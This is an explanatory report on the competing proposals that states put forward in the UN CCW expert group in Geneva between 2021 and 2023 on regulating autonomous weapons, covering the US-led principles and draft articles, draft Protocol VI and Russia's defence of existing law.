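# Rival state proposals on autonomous weapons in the UN expert group in Geneva, 2021–2023

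## What were governments discussing, and why did 2021 end without an agreed text?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action after a person activates it. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans particular kinds of arms. Between 2021 and 2023, they submitted rival texts. The United States and several allies proposed non-binding principles and, later, a set of draft articles. A mostly Latin American group drafted a binding protocol, and Russia maintained that existing law was enough. These rival proposals followed a failed attempt in 2021 to write down what governments already agreed on.

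### The Convention and the expert group

The CCW itself contains mostly general provisions. Its rules on weapons are in separate protocols, including ones on incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Article 8 lets a review conference consider additional protocols on weapons that the existing ones do not cover, according to documents of the CCW Third Review Conference. A ban on autonomous weapons would also take the form of a protocol, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*.

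The CCW's member states first agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings on the subject, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Since 2017 the talks have run through a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems ("GGE on LAWS" in official papers), or expert group for short. The name is a little misleading, because any member state may attend and most participants speak for governments, though international organisations and campaign groups also take part. The group cannot make law and reports to the CCW's member states, who make the decisions.

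Both bodies work by consensus, so a text passes only if no state formally objects. In *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate*, Acheson (2021), writing for a peace organisation that supports a ban, calls this an absolute veto for every delegation. The tone is partisan, but the description of the mechanics is fair, because one government's objection is enough to remove a paragraph that all the others support.

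### Three rules on attacks

Every government in the expert group accepts that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law on conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons. Three of its rules concern attacks. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets, so a crew may fire on an enemy tank but not on the bus of civilians behind it. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the military gain. A commander may not, for example, level an occupied apartment block to destroy one parked truck. The rule on precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as striking a bridge at night when nobody is crossing it.

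A soldier with a rifle can apply the rules of international humanitarian law (IHL) at the moment of firing, but someone who launches an autonomous weapon has to apply them beforehand, perhaps without knowing which object the weapon will strike or exactly when. *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* (Bruun, 2022) describes how delegations drew opposite conclusions from this. Austria, Brazil and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that the rules require value judgements that people cannot hand to machines. France, Japan, Russia and the United States replied that IHL does not explicitly require human involvement, and that delegating some tasks to machines may improve compliance.

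### What the 2019 principles left open

In 2018 the expert group listed ten "possible" guiding principles. A year later it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh, and the CCW's member states adopted the list in November 2019. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin (2020), in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, print it in full. In summary:

- IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons (a). Humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine (b), and the weapons must operate within a responsible human chain of command (d).
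- Interaction between humans and machines should ensure that use is lawful. Its form may vary with the weapon and the setting (c).
- States must carry out a legal review, a check on whether international law would forbid a new weapon's use (e). They should guard against hacking, theft by terrorists and proliferation (f), and assess and reduce risks during development (g).
- States should consider how the technology might help them to comply with the law (h), should not treat it as though it were human (i), and should not hamper peaceful uses (j).
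- The CCW offers an appropriate framework for the subject, balancing military necessity against humanitarian concerns (k).

Much of this was already law or common ground. The *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) by Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons policy, points out that no state had ever argued that IHL did not apply. It treats principle (c) as a useful addition but "only as a placeholder" for later work, since the principle gives little guidance on how people are to keep control. It also notes that principle (k) calls the CCW "an" appropriate framework, not "the" appropriate framework, which left governments free to take the matter elsewhere.

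States did not settle on a definition of autonomous weapons. They broadly agreed to concentrate on autonomy in selecting and engaging targets, and accepted that autonomy is a matter of degree with no clear dividing line. But Russia insisted at a session in August 2019 that autonomy was not a key characteristic, because many existing weapons already have it. India wanted to look for a capacity to learn or to redefine a mission, which Costa Rica and Peru found too narrow. In 2021 a majority objected to the word "lethal" in the group's title because non-lethal weapons can also break IHL, but India, Israel and Russia defended it. The group settled on a provisional definition only much later. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), it covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

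Governments also disagreed about the human role. Most spoke of "human control". The United States preferred "human judgement", which is close to the wording of its own military directive, and had "human control" removed as a stand-alone phrase from the group's 2019 report. The choice of word matters in practice because a commander can exercise judgement before launch and then let the weapon operate on its own, whereas control suggests some power over it after launch.

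Whether any of this required new law was the question underneath, and the principles did not touch it.

### The proposals of 2021

Delegations had a deadline in 2021 because the group's mandate ran out that year and the CCW's five-yearly review conference was in December. They met for 20 days, more than in any previous year, in three sessions that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, dates to August, late September and early December.

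On 5 August Chile and Mexico introduced elements of a legally binding instrument, building on an earlier text they had written with Brazil. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023), a comparison for the UN's disarmament research institute, sets out what they proposed. The instrument would have banned weapons that humans cannot control, or whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain. For other weapons with autonomous functions, the operator would have had to know that limits of time and place applied, approve the operational context, supervise constantly, and be able to interrupt the weapon and switch it off. Chile and Mexico argued that existing law was insufficient because it was written on the assumption that a human would make value judgements when force was applied. They also warned that separate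 national measures would produce uneven standards.

France and Germany favoured national measures. Their outline combined principles that would build on the 2019 list with practical steps that each state would implement at home. They would have ruled out weapons operating outside a responsible human chain of command, but accepted that a machine might perform some of the calculations involved in identifying a target, up to the point of engagement. Humans would keep "appropriate" or "sufficient" control of everything else, including the ability to deactivate the weapon unless that was technically not feasible. Under that exception, an underwater drone out of radio contact might satisfy the Franco-German condition but fail the Chilean and Mexican one.

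The group's chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, drew on both strands of opinion in a paper that he revised from August. He took from France and Germany the distinction between "fully" autonomous weapons, which would be banned, and "partially" autonomous ones, which would be regulated. Several delegations doubted that weapons could be divided by level of autonomy.

States came closer to agreeing on a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, than on which weapons to prohibit. Bruun reports growing support for this approach during 2021, along with an emerging preference for regulating weapons by how they are used and prohibiting any that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. IHL already forbids the use of such weapons, so a government could endorse the ban and still hold that no new law was needed. Supporters of a treaty also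 wanted to prohibit weapons that are inherently unpredictable or that operate without meaningful human control, a proposed standard for how much human judgement and power to intervene must remain. The ICRC, which called for binding rules in May 2021, also wanted to bar autonomous weapons from targeting people. France, the Netherlands and Switzerland questioned whether the ICRC's proposed limits on targets were legally feasible.

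### How the draft report became a chair's summary

Pecsteen circulated a draft report on 22 November. He proposed first recording the common ground in a political declaration, then giving the group a new mandate to work on an "instrument". *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021), by Stop Killer Robots, the coalition campaigning for a treaty, quotes the draft mandate as one to "negotiate an instrument".

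Both steps met resistance. India, Turkey and the United States thought the declaration went too far beyond language the group had already agreed. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico thought a declaration repeating the 2019 principles would be pointless. The United States objected that the word "instrument" suggested a binding treaty. Russia opposed the whole plan and asked only to renew the 2019 mandate. Pecsteen appealed for "constructive ambiguity", without success, and two further revisions on 6 and 7 December did not produce agreement.

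On 8 December, the last day, delegations cut the substance from the draft report, leaving only the few paragraphs they could agree on. One of these recorded that the group had considered various proposals and reached no consensus. The report made no recommendation on a future mandate. Pecsteen issued the material meant for the declaration as a chairperson's summary, under his own responsibility and without the standing of an agreed text.

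Accounts differ on who was to blame. Boulanin's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, the following year's counterpart to Bruun's chapter, attributes much of the failure to Russia and a handful of others, "India and Cuba in particular". The campaign Stop Killer Robots names the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia. These lists conflict less than they appear to, because Boulanin is describing opposition to most of the draft's contents, while the campaign is describing opposition to any move towards regulation. Cuba had called for a binding treaty, so hostility to new rules is unlikely to explain its place on Boulanin's list. Russia appears on both lists, and many delegations regarded its opposition as a significant obstacle.

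### A mandate that everyone could accept

The expert group had given the Sixth Review Conference nothing to adopt when it opened on 13 December. Diplomats settled a new mandate in closed informal talks, and the conference approved it. According to UNODA, the group was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". It could take into account "the example of existing protocols within the Convention" and "other options related to ...", and was also to build on its own earlier conclusions.

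Each camp could accept that sentence because each could read its own aim into it. The existing protocols are binding, so states that wanted a treaty could cite them as the model for another. "Other options" left room for the voluntary code of conduct that the United States had been promoting, and the words "negotiate" and "instrument" no longer appeared. Russia came close to getting the simple renewal it had asked for, and Boulanin judges that the new mandate mainly extended the old one. The words "by consensus" also meant that Russia, like any other state, could still block a measure it disliked.

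Delegations accepted the outcome reluctantly. Acheson reports that nearly every delegation that spoke on 16 December regretted the lack of ambition. Austria said it was not convinced by "the logic of something being better than nothing". The American delegation answered that disappointment was not the same as failure. Sixteen states, including Germany, Brazil and South Africa, issued a joint statement urging governments to use the veto "responsibly and seldom". The conference gave the group ten meeting days for 2022, although most delegations had wanted 15 or 20.

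### The papers that followed

In response to the invitation to "consider proposals", states submitted a series of non-binding working papers to the group. In two of them, states tried to spell out the two-tier approach without insisting on a treaty.

In July 2022, seven European states, including France and Germany, proposed outlawing lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating other lethal weapons with autonomous features (2022/WP.7). Canada responded that keeping human control throughout a weapon's life did not necessarily mean controlling every system in real time, according to Acheson's *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* (2022).

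China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones (2022/WP.6). An unacceptable weapon would be lethal, free of human intervention throughout its task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate in whom it kills, and able to learn beyond human expectations. China insisted that a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, so the prohibited class would be very small and would exclude any weapon that could be switched off.

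The table sets these beside the other main papers. "Binding" refers to the outcome that the sponsors sought.

| Paper | Sponsors | Date | Binding? | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles and good practices (2022/WP.2) | Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, UK, US | March 2022 | No | Restate IHL and add voluntary good practices |
| IHL document (2022/WP.1) | UK | March 2022 | No | Write a manual on applying IHL |
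| Roadmap (2022/WP.3) | Argentina, Philippines and eight others | March 2022 | Yes | Open negotiations on a new protocol |
| Paper on future work (2022/WP.4) | 23 states, including Austria, Mexico and Switzerland | April 2022 | Yes, as Boulanin classifies it | Prohibit some weapons; limit targets, duration and area for others |
| Elements (2022/WP.5) | Chile, Mexico | August 2021; resubmitted 2022 | Yes | Ban uncontrollable weapons; require constant supervision of others |
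| Chinese paper (2022/WP.6) | China | July 2022 | Possible legal ban for the unacceptable class; national measures for the rest | Separate unacceptable from acceptable weapons |
| European two-tier paper (2022/WP.7) | Finland, France, Germany, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden | July 2022 | Left open | Outlaw weapons outside human control; regulate others |
| Draft Protocol VI (2022/WP.8) | Argentina, Philippines and others | July 2022 | Yes | Add a sixth protocol to the CCW |
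| Application of international law (2022/WP.9) | Russia | July 2022 | No | Apply existing IHL |
| Draft articles | US-led group | 2023 | Left open | Set out prohibitions and other measures based on IHL |

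## What would the US-led texts of 2022 and 2023 have required?

Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States tabled *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022) on 7 March 2022 as working paper 2022/WP.2. The same governments submitted *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) a year later. Both texts combine existing IHL with voluntary advice, and neither creates legal obligations. The draft articles give more detail about what a commander should consider before relying on an autonomous weapon.

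Listing good practices was a change of position for the United States. Its working paper *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) had called codifying best practices impractical because new technology might soon make them obsolete. By September 2020, in the statement *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), its delegation was urging the expert group to compile them.

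### The 2022 text: scope and prohibitions

Paragraph 11 of *Principles and Good Practices* says that the paper's principles "may be of particular relevance" to uses in which an operator relies on autonomous functions to select and engage targets with lethal force, without identifying a specific target before activation. Soldiers who fire a Javelin missile at a tank they have picked out fall outside that description, although the missile homes in on its own. A pilot who launches an anti-radar missile to find whatever emitter matches its programming may fall within it. The paper does not define an autonomous weapon, and paragraph 11 does not draw a legal boundary around these uses.

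Paragraph 16 rules out the use of weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate, or that cannot otherwise be used in accordance with IHL. States had adopted this wording at the December 2021 review conference. Japan welcomed it in *Statement delivered by Ambassador Ichiro Ogasawara of Japan* (2022) as the first such criteria in a final document, though the expert group's 2019 report already contained almost the same sentence.

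Paragraph 17 extends the prohibition to design. Developers must not design weapons to attack civilians, to cause civilian harm that would invariably be excessive, or to carry out attacks for which the human command using the weapon would not be responsible. They must also develop weapons so that users can anticipate and control the effects, as far as distinction and proportionality require in the circumstances. Anand and Puscas describe this last requirement as a positive obligation, in contrast to the ban that Chile and Mexico wanted on weapons with effects that nobody can sufficiently understand. The phrase "in the circumstances" makes compliance depend on where a force uses the weapon, so the same system might meet the requirement in the open sea but not in a town.

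*Intersessional meeting on autonomous weapons highlights two paths forward* (Acheson, 2022) reports that in April 2022 the United Kingdom said it found the idea of constraining a weapon's functionality challenging. New Zealand, on the other side of the debate, replied by pointing to this provision, paragraph 17(d), which the United Kingdom had co-sponsored.

### The 2022 text: voluntary practices

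Bracketed notes trace 17 of the 29 paragraphs after the preamble, in whole or in part, to the Convention or to texts that states had already agreed. Several others restate international humanitarian law without a note. Most of the new material concerns practice, where the usual verb is "can" instead of "must".

Paragraph 26 lists twelve practices for the relationship between people and weapons. Militaries can test weapons under realistic conditions, train operators to understand the limits of the autonomous functions, provide readable controls, restrict use through rules of engagement, and report and investigate possible violations. According to *Building a foundation to protect humanity* (Varella and Pytlak, 2022), the United States counted eight of the twelve as coming from documents the group had already adopted and four as new.

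States must conduct a legal review to determine whether international law would forbid a new weapon, but each may choose its own method. The sponsors suggested that reviewers should understand the weapon's capabilities, planned uses and likely effects, and should recommend practical measures to keep its use lawful. In April 2022, Argentina objected that countries which import weapons have less capacity to assess them than producers do, and it wanted a treaty to standardise reviews. Austria also raised an objection that month, asking whether a weapon that begins to function differently after its review would need a new one. Paragraph 29 requires a review of any "modification that significantly changes the use" of an existing weapon, but it is unclear whether a change learned by the weapon's own software would count.

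The last group of practices is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", such as a strike on civilians or on the wrong military target. Measures can include limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation, as well as self-destruct mechanisms and steps against automation bias, operators' tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In June 2022 the campaign group Article 36 argued that limits on area and duration should be legal rules, even if states apply them case by case. The American delegation replied that reducing accidents is a practical problem, best solved by studying good practice. Treaty supporters wanted much the same limits, so the two sides disagreed here mainly about the limits' legal status.

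Under paragraph 36, states "intend to" implement the text "as appropriate" in their national systems, share their policies voluntarily, and develop the practices further by consensus. A government could therefore adopt none of the new practices and say that none was appropriate.

### The 2023 draft articles

The six governments submitted their new text for the March 2023 session, and its first revision is dated 13 March. UNODA (2023) lists Poland as a seventh sponsor of the second revision. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined by 2024, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024), and Czechia had joined by 2025, according to its 2025 counterpart.

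Klare (2023) writes in *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons* that the 2023 draft draws heavily on the political declaration on military AI that the United States released in February 2023. The 2022 text is the more obvious source, since the draft repeats whole passages of it. The State Department (2023) told the news site Breaking Defense that the declaration was complementary to the work in Geneva but independent of it.

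This time the sponsors defined an autonomous weapon, for the purposes of the draft, as one that can identify, choose and attack targets with lethal force after activation, "without further intervention by an operator". *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* links this wording to the definition that the US Defense Department had adopted that January, which dropped the word "human" before "operator". The two definitions are close, but the department's does not mention lethal force. Article 36 (2023) objected to limiting the definition to lethal force, arguing that death is a possible outcome of using any weapon and does not characterise a particular kind.

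*Article 1* repeats the ban on weapons that nobody could use lawfully, along with the design prohibitions of 2022. For all other autonomous weapons, it recommends rigorous testing, a legal review and consideration of features that would protect civilians, though developers need not build these in. The features are the same as in the earlier list and include limits on targets, time and area.

*Article 2* contains the most original provision, which would require a combatant who relies on autonomous functions to do so in good faith, on the information available, and with due diligence. Whether the reliance is lawful may depend on the function's expected performance, the alternatives consistent with customary military practice, and the urgency of the situation. A ship's crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile would have a stronger case for relying on automation than a unit with an hour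 to check a suspected target itself.

*Article 3* sets two conditions for distinction. First, commanders and operators must intend either to strike "specific or potential" targets that are military objectives, or to keep the enemy out of a location that is itself a military objective by operating the weapon inside it. Second, the weapon must be reliable enough, in the circumstances, to direct force at such targets or stay within such a location. The 2018 paper by the United States suggests the kind of weapon intended, such as one confined to an enemy headquarters complex or one with sensors that detect a signal only military equipment emits. The word "potential" means that a commander need not know which individual objects the weapon will hit. The draft gives no figure for "adequate reliability" and no method of measuring it.

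*Article 4* forbids a commander to use the weapon after concluding that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Commanders should weigh the relevant information they have, which may include:

- the presence of civilians in the area while the weapon is operating;
- how many military targets it could engage there;
- how well it identifies, selects and engages them;
- the danger to civilians when it does so;
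- the effectiveness of any precautions;
- the expected benefit, such as protecting friendly forces or diverting the enemy's attention.

These factors adapt proportionality to a weapon whose individual strikes nobody has chosen. The commander cannot weigh the value of one known target against the risk to people near it, and instead makes the comparison for a whole area and period. The ban depends on an assessment that the article does not expressly require a commander to make. The general IHL rule, which the sponsors reproduced in an annex, would probably fill this small gap.

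Article 5 requires commanders and planners to assess which precautions are feasible, such as changing the time or place of the operation, warning civilians, monitoring the weapon or choosing a different munition. Its second paragraph also says that commanders may need to consider using an autonomous weapon as a precaution where that would spare civilians. Critics who regarded these weapons as inherently dangerous could hardly accept a provision that treats them as a possible safeguard.

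Under *Article 6*, on accountability, states should deploy autonomous weapons only within a system that includes training in IHL, a responsible human chain of command, domestic law for holding personnel to account, and the reporting and investigation of incidents. They should also provide usable controls, guidance and rules of engagement.

Under Article 7, the draft neither creates any legal obligation nor authorises states to depart from one. The word "prohibitions" in the title therefore refers to prohibitions that the sponsors found in existing law.

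### What changed between the two texts

| | *Principles and Good Practices*, 2022 | Draft articles, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | 36 paragraphs, with agreed language throughout | Seven articles; earlier agreed language mostly in annexes |
| Coverage | Uses in which the operator has not picked a specific target | Weapons able to identify, select and engage targets with lethal force |
| Reliance on autonomy | Human judgements in good faith | Good faith and due diligence, with three factors |
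| Limits on targets, time and area | Measures that "can" reduce risk | Features that developers "should" consider |
| Legal review | Separate section with four suggested practices | One clause in Article 1; earlier agreed wording in an annex |
| Legal effect | National implementation "as appropriate" | No new legal obligation |

The 2023 definition covers more than paragraph 11 did, because it depends on what the weapon can do rather than on what an operator did on a given occasion. A missile battery with both a manual and an automatic mode would meet the earlier description only when its crew used the automatic mode, but it would always meet the 2023 definition.

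The 2023 text was worded more firmly in places than the 2022 text, but it added no category of banned weapon. Neither text included the ban on using autonomous weapons to target people that the ICRC had proposed in 2021.

### Why "meaningful human control" is missing

The operative provisions of both texts do not use this phrase. Users must be able to control the weapon's effects, but only as far as distinction and proportionality require. No provision obliges an operator to supervise the weapon after launch or to be able to stop it. Article 5 lists monitoring as one possible precaution. Human intervention in a weapon's operation appears only in an annex of earlier conclusions, as something that "could" happen where feasible.

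The United States mainly argues that control over a weapon differs from judgement about the use of force. In 2018 it argued that an operator may control every function of a weapon and still approve each strike by reflex. Automation can also carry out human intentions better than manual control does. One US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and then returns control to the pilot, and the Phalanx defensive gun hits incoming missiles faster than a human gunner could. The United States also argues in the paper that control systems vary too much for lessons from one weapon to apply to others, and that existing IHL treaties do not treat human control as an end in itself. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it confirmed that it does not use the phrase in its own policies.

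The example of the reflexive operator is weaker than it first appears, because supporters of the standard added the word "meaningful" to exclude such nominal control. Phalanx is a good argument against requiring human approval of every shot, but the elements that Chile and Mexico had proposed called for constant supervision and an off switch, which a warship's crew can provide. Israel took a harder line than the American papers, denying in March 2023 that IHL requires human control at all, as Acheson (2023) reports in *Taking on the War-Builders*.

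### How much of this was already law?

According to *We will not weaponise our way out of horror* (Acheson, 2022), Stop Killer Robots complained in March 2022 that the first text restated existing law without setting new standards. A year later, Mexico and Chile argued that if existing law were always enough, there would be no reason to have the CCW. Acheson (2023) argues in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox* that the opposing position is circular, since governments maintain that existing law is sufficient and then argue that it contains no inherent ban on autonomous weapons because it does not mention them.

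The critics are right about the legal effect of the draft articles, which would not have made any previously lawful weapon unlawful, as Article 7 makes clear. The United States has said that the draft follows the two-tier approach, but that is true only if the prohibited tier consists of weapons that IHL already forbids and the regulated tier consists of advice on applying IHL.

The criticism is less fair to the content, at least in 2023. IHL requires commanders in general terms to take feasible precautions and avoid excessive harm. Articles 2 to 4 add specifics that IHL's general wording does not mention: the performance of target-recognition software, how reliably a weapon stays inside its boundary, and the alternatives to relying on automation. An officer planning an attack or a lawyer reviewing a weapon could work from these articles. In *States make progress on policy at UN discussions*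 (2023), Stop Killer Robots itself credited the draft with "valuable suggestions" on limiting the duration, scope and scale of force, but criticised the absence of binding rules.

Palestine argued in March 2023 that nearly every delegation valued predictability, explainability and traceability, but that IHL codified none of them. The draft articles partly cover predictability, by requiring that users be able to anticipate a weapon's effects, but their operative provisions contain nothing specific on explainability or traceability.

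### Was it the most that states could agree on?

According to Acheson, Japan, South Korea and the United States argued in April 2022 that the joint text had the best chance of consensus. Australia called it a "realistic deliverable". The American delegation said no other proposal was as "progressive", because the others were about future work. France, which was not a sponsor, thought the group could adopt a code of conduct in 2022 that would lead to national policies. Several delegations had reportedly found the text a reasonable compromise at the March session, but the evidence is second-hand because the webcast was off.

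The Philippines replied in April that there was no consensus on the American-led vision either. Austria did not want an agreement just for the sake of having one. Ireland would work on codes of conduct only after states had drawn up a framework of prohibitions and regulations. Palestine and Panama questioned how anyone could compile good practices for weapons that their developers said did not yet exist. The United States has since said that its definition covers Phalanx and the Aegis naval defence system, both in use for decades. Under that definition, states do have practice to compile, but it comes from defensive systems and may offer little guidance on a weapon that searches for people or vehicles on land.

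The objections concerned the text's purpose more than its contents. By June the Philippines agreed with the text's provisions on voluntary measures and suggested annexing them to a treaty. Spain had suggested a similar combination in March. Japan had said from the start that the principles would be a useful reference if treaty negotiations began, and Canada argued in 2023 that guidelines did not rule out a later treaty.

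The State Department made the same offer more directly in March 2023. It thought negotiations would probably fail because governments still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they were trying to solve. It argued that any responsible treaty would need IHL to be clarified, so treaty supporters should back the joint proposal "as an intermediate step". Palestine had already objected a year earlier that anything short of a binding instrument might create the impression of an achievement while leaving the weapons uncontrolled.

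The later US position gives that worry some support. In 2024 the United States still thought the time was not right to negotiate a treaty, and wanted the group first to clarify the law and then to determine whether it had any gaps. The United States could fairly answer that the group had never taken the intermediate step of adopting the draft articles. But its plan left open whether treaty negotiations would follow that step.

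## What did the draft Protocol VI and the Russian papers propose instead?

The US-led sponsors put off treaty negotiations, perhaps indefinitely. A mostly Latin American group wanted to start them at once and drafted a sixth CCW protocol as a basis, while Russia argued that there was nothing to negotiate. The group and Russia disagreed most sharply about meaningful human control, which the protocol would have made a legal duty. Russia thought the phrase had little to do with law.

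### From the roadmap to the draft protocol

Argentina and nine other delegations set out a plan in their *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* in March 2022. The expert group would record the points on which governments already agreed, develop them in a report to the CCW's member states, and recommend a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Five of the ten delegations were Latin American (Argentina, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Panama and Uruguay). The others were Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Palestine, the Philippines and Sierra Leone.

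The plan overstated how much governments agreed on. The outline was supposed to develop the common ground, but the sponsors included a statement that new binding rules were needed, a position Russia had rejected the previous September.

In July the sponsors turned the outline into Argentina and others' *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), which has seven short articles. The official version names eleven sponsors, with Ecuador and El Salvador added and Palestine missing. UNODA's page for the session lists only eight, probably because three signed up late. For the May 2023 revision, UNODA lists fourteen sponsors, the same eleven plus Colombia, Palestine and Peru. Chile and the Dominican Republic had added their support by May 2024.

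The draft used the two-tier approach, which the vast majority of participating states supported by then, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* of July 2022. Evan Garcia, the Philippine ambassador in Geneva, told the Philippine News Agency that the aim was to stop machines from taking over life-or-death decisions or reducing people to data. The ICRC had requested a specific rule against weapons that target people, but the draft contains none and relies on human control to achieve Garcia's aim.

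### What the protocol would have required

Article 2 defines an autonomous weapon much as the US-led proposal of 2023 does, but it leaves out lethality, so a drone that only disabled vehicles would count. The sponsors had argued in the roadmap that negotiators did not need an exact technical definition, partly because the technology changes quickly.

Article 3 of the draft would have forbidden states to develop, produce, possess, acquire, deploy, transfer or use certain autonomous weapons "under any circumstances". IHL deals mainly with how armed forces use weapons, although it also requires a legal review beforehand. A state could therefore have broken the protocol by keeping or selling a prohibited weapon, even if it never used it.

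States would also have had duties that applied more widely:

- **Human control.** They would have to retain meaningful human control throughout the life of any weapon with autonomous functions, "including by remote or controlled deactivation".
- **Biased data.** Weapons must not rely on data that can perpetuate or amplify social biases, including racial and gender bias. Software that learned from unrepresentative images might, for instance, mistake civilian men for fighters.
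- **Registration.** Each state would regulate how it registers, tracks and analyses autonomous weapons, so that it could hold developers and manufacturers to account as well as commanders.
- **Review.** A state would have to review new weapons and any modification that changes a weapon's effects or use, even if the weapon's own learning caused the change. This settles the question that Austria had raised in April about weapons that begin to function differently after a review.
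- **Transparency.** States would be open about "all aspects" of development, including their review procedures.

The duties on biased data and on "lasting environmental damage" refer to weapon systems in general, so they could apply to an ordinary howitzer. The transparency clause has no exception for military secrets, although a neighbouring clause on research mentions national security. Few governments that develop advanced weapons are likely to accept the transparency clause as written.

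Draft Protocol VI provided for only light enforcement, with no inspections. Parties would have to prevent and suppress violations on their own territory and consult one another about problems. They would meet every year and send compliance reports to the CCW's small secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, which would circulate them before the meeting. The parties could also add a technical annex and update it regularly, and they might have used it to set more precise limits. Like the CCW's other protocols, this one would have bound only the states that joined it.

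### The "and" in Article 3

Article 3 sets two conditions for the ban, joined by "and". The first is that the weapon's autonomous functions are designed for attacks outside meaningful human control. The second is that its use does not comply with the principles of IHL or "the dictates of public conscience".

If both conditions are necessary, the ban is narrow. It would not cover a weapon that nobody could supervise or stop, as long as its use was lawful and did not offend public conscience. IHL already forbids unlawful uses, so the ban would add to the rules on use only by forbidding lawful uses that offend public conscience. The phrase "public conscience" comes from the Martens clause, a customary rule that protects people under the principles of humanity and public conscience in cases that treaties do not cover. Russia had already denied that these principles alone could justify a prohibition.

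On a more generous reading, the "and" may connect two items in a list of banned weapons. A government might also believe that any attack outside meaningful human control offends public conscience, in which case any weapon that met the first condition would also meet the second.

The roadmap had the same structure, so the word was not a slip made in July. The roadmap referred to attacks outside "a responsible chain of human command and control" and to weapons whose use "cannot comply" with the law. The July draft changed this to "does not comply", which is harder to apply to development because engineers can ask what a weapon is capable of but do not know how someone will use it. Chile and Mexico's *Elements for a Legally Binding Instrument* (2022) avoids the difficulty by listing three bans. The first covers weapons that humans cannot control, whether or not anyone could use them lawfully.

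The 2023 revision appears to have solved the problem. In a submission to a 2024 United Nations report, the sponsors mention "improved language" on this prohibition and describe a ban on weapons that nobody can use with meaningful human control. They also call for rules on weapons "without meaningful human control or in the absence of compliance with international law", where "or" has replaced "and". This is the sponsors' own summary, so it is better evidence of their intent than of how a lawyer would interpret the revised article.

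The revised draft Protocol VI also has separate articles for prohibitions and regulations, and the regulations draw on the draft articles that the US-led group had presented in March 2023. People would need to be able to limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its use. States would also have to test weapons rigorously and restrict the complexity of the weapons' data processing, so that operators could understand and predict what the weapons would do. By May 2023, the two groups' proposals therefore had a good deal of practical content in common, but only the Protocol VI group wanted to make it binding.

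### Could meaningful human control work as a legal standard?

The July draft's definition requires people to exercise enough judgement to preserve human agency, responsibility, proportionality and accountability in decisions to use a weapon. It also requires that operators be able to supervise the weapon effectively, intervene to direct it or hold it back, and abort its operation.

The second part is fairly easy to check, since an operator either can or cannot call off an attack. The first is harder to check, because it requires as much judgement as is "necessary" but doesn't define how much that is. The roadmap was slightly more specific. It required that someone be able to judge whether an attack's effects are morally and legally acceptable, and that a human user be responsible for those effects.

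However, the roadmap was inconsistent about context. It described meaningful human control as dynamic and dependent on the situation, but three paragraphs later declared that such control can never, "by definition", include a weapon that selects and engages targets with lethal force if those targets were not identified before activation. Paragraph 11 of the US-led principles, from the same month, describes a very similar use of weapons but offers advice on it. The July draft does not repeat the roadmap's declaration.

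Requiring the ability to abort causes another difficulty. Article 3 requires meaningful human control over any weapon "incorporating autonomy", which might include the Javelin anti-tank missile, and a soldier cannot abort a Javelin after firing it. The sponsors probably did not want to outlaw the missile, but their text contains no exception.

More recent drafting in the expert group has avoided the phrase "meaningful human control". According to the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), states "should" ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This wording combines "judgement", the term the United States preferred, with "control", the term treaty supporters preferred.

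### Russia's case for existing law

Russia explained its reasons most fully in *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021). It argued that international humanitarian law applies to every weapon, whatever its technology, and does not need adapting for autonomous ones. It therefore opposed a treaty and a moratorium, and thought it too early even to discuss rules of conduct. It wanted the expert group to analyse how existing law applies.

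Russia's best practical argument is that tired or frightened operators make mistakes, and autonomous functions may reduce the number of accidental attacks on civilians. A ban on highly autonomous weapons could then lead to more deaths. Russia weakened this argument by listing an operator's "ethical, religious or moral values" among the sources of harm, alongside mental and physical state. Supporters of human control want it largely so that those values inform decisions to attack.

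Russia also reasonably objected to relying on public conscience. Attitudes to technology may change as people gain experience of it, so a permanent ban might outlast the opinions that produced it. But this argument applies only to a ban based on ethics, not to one based on a weapon's unpredictability.

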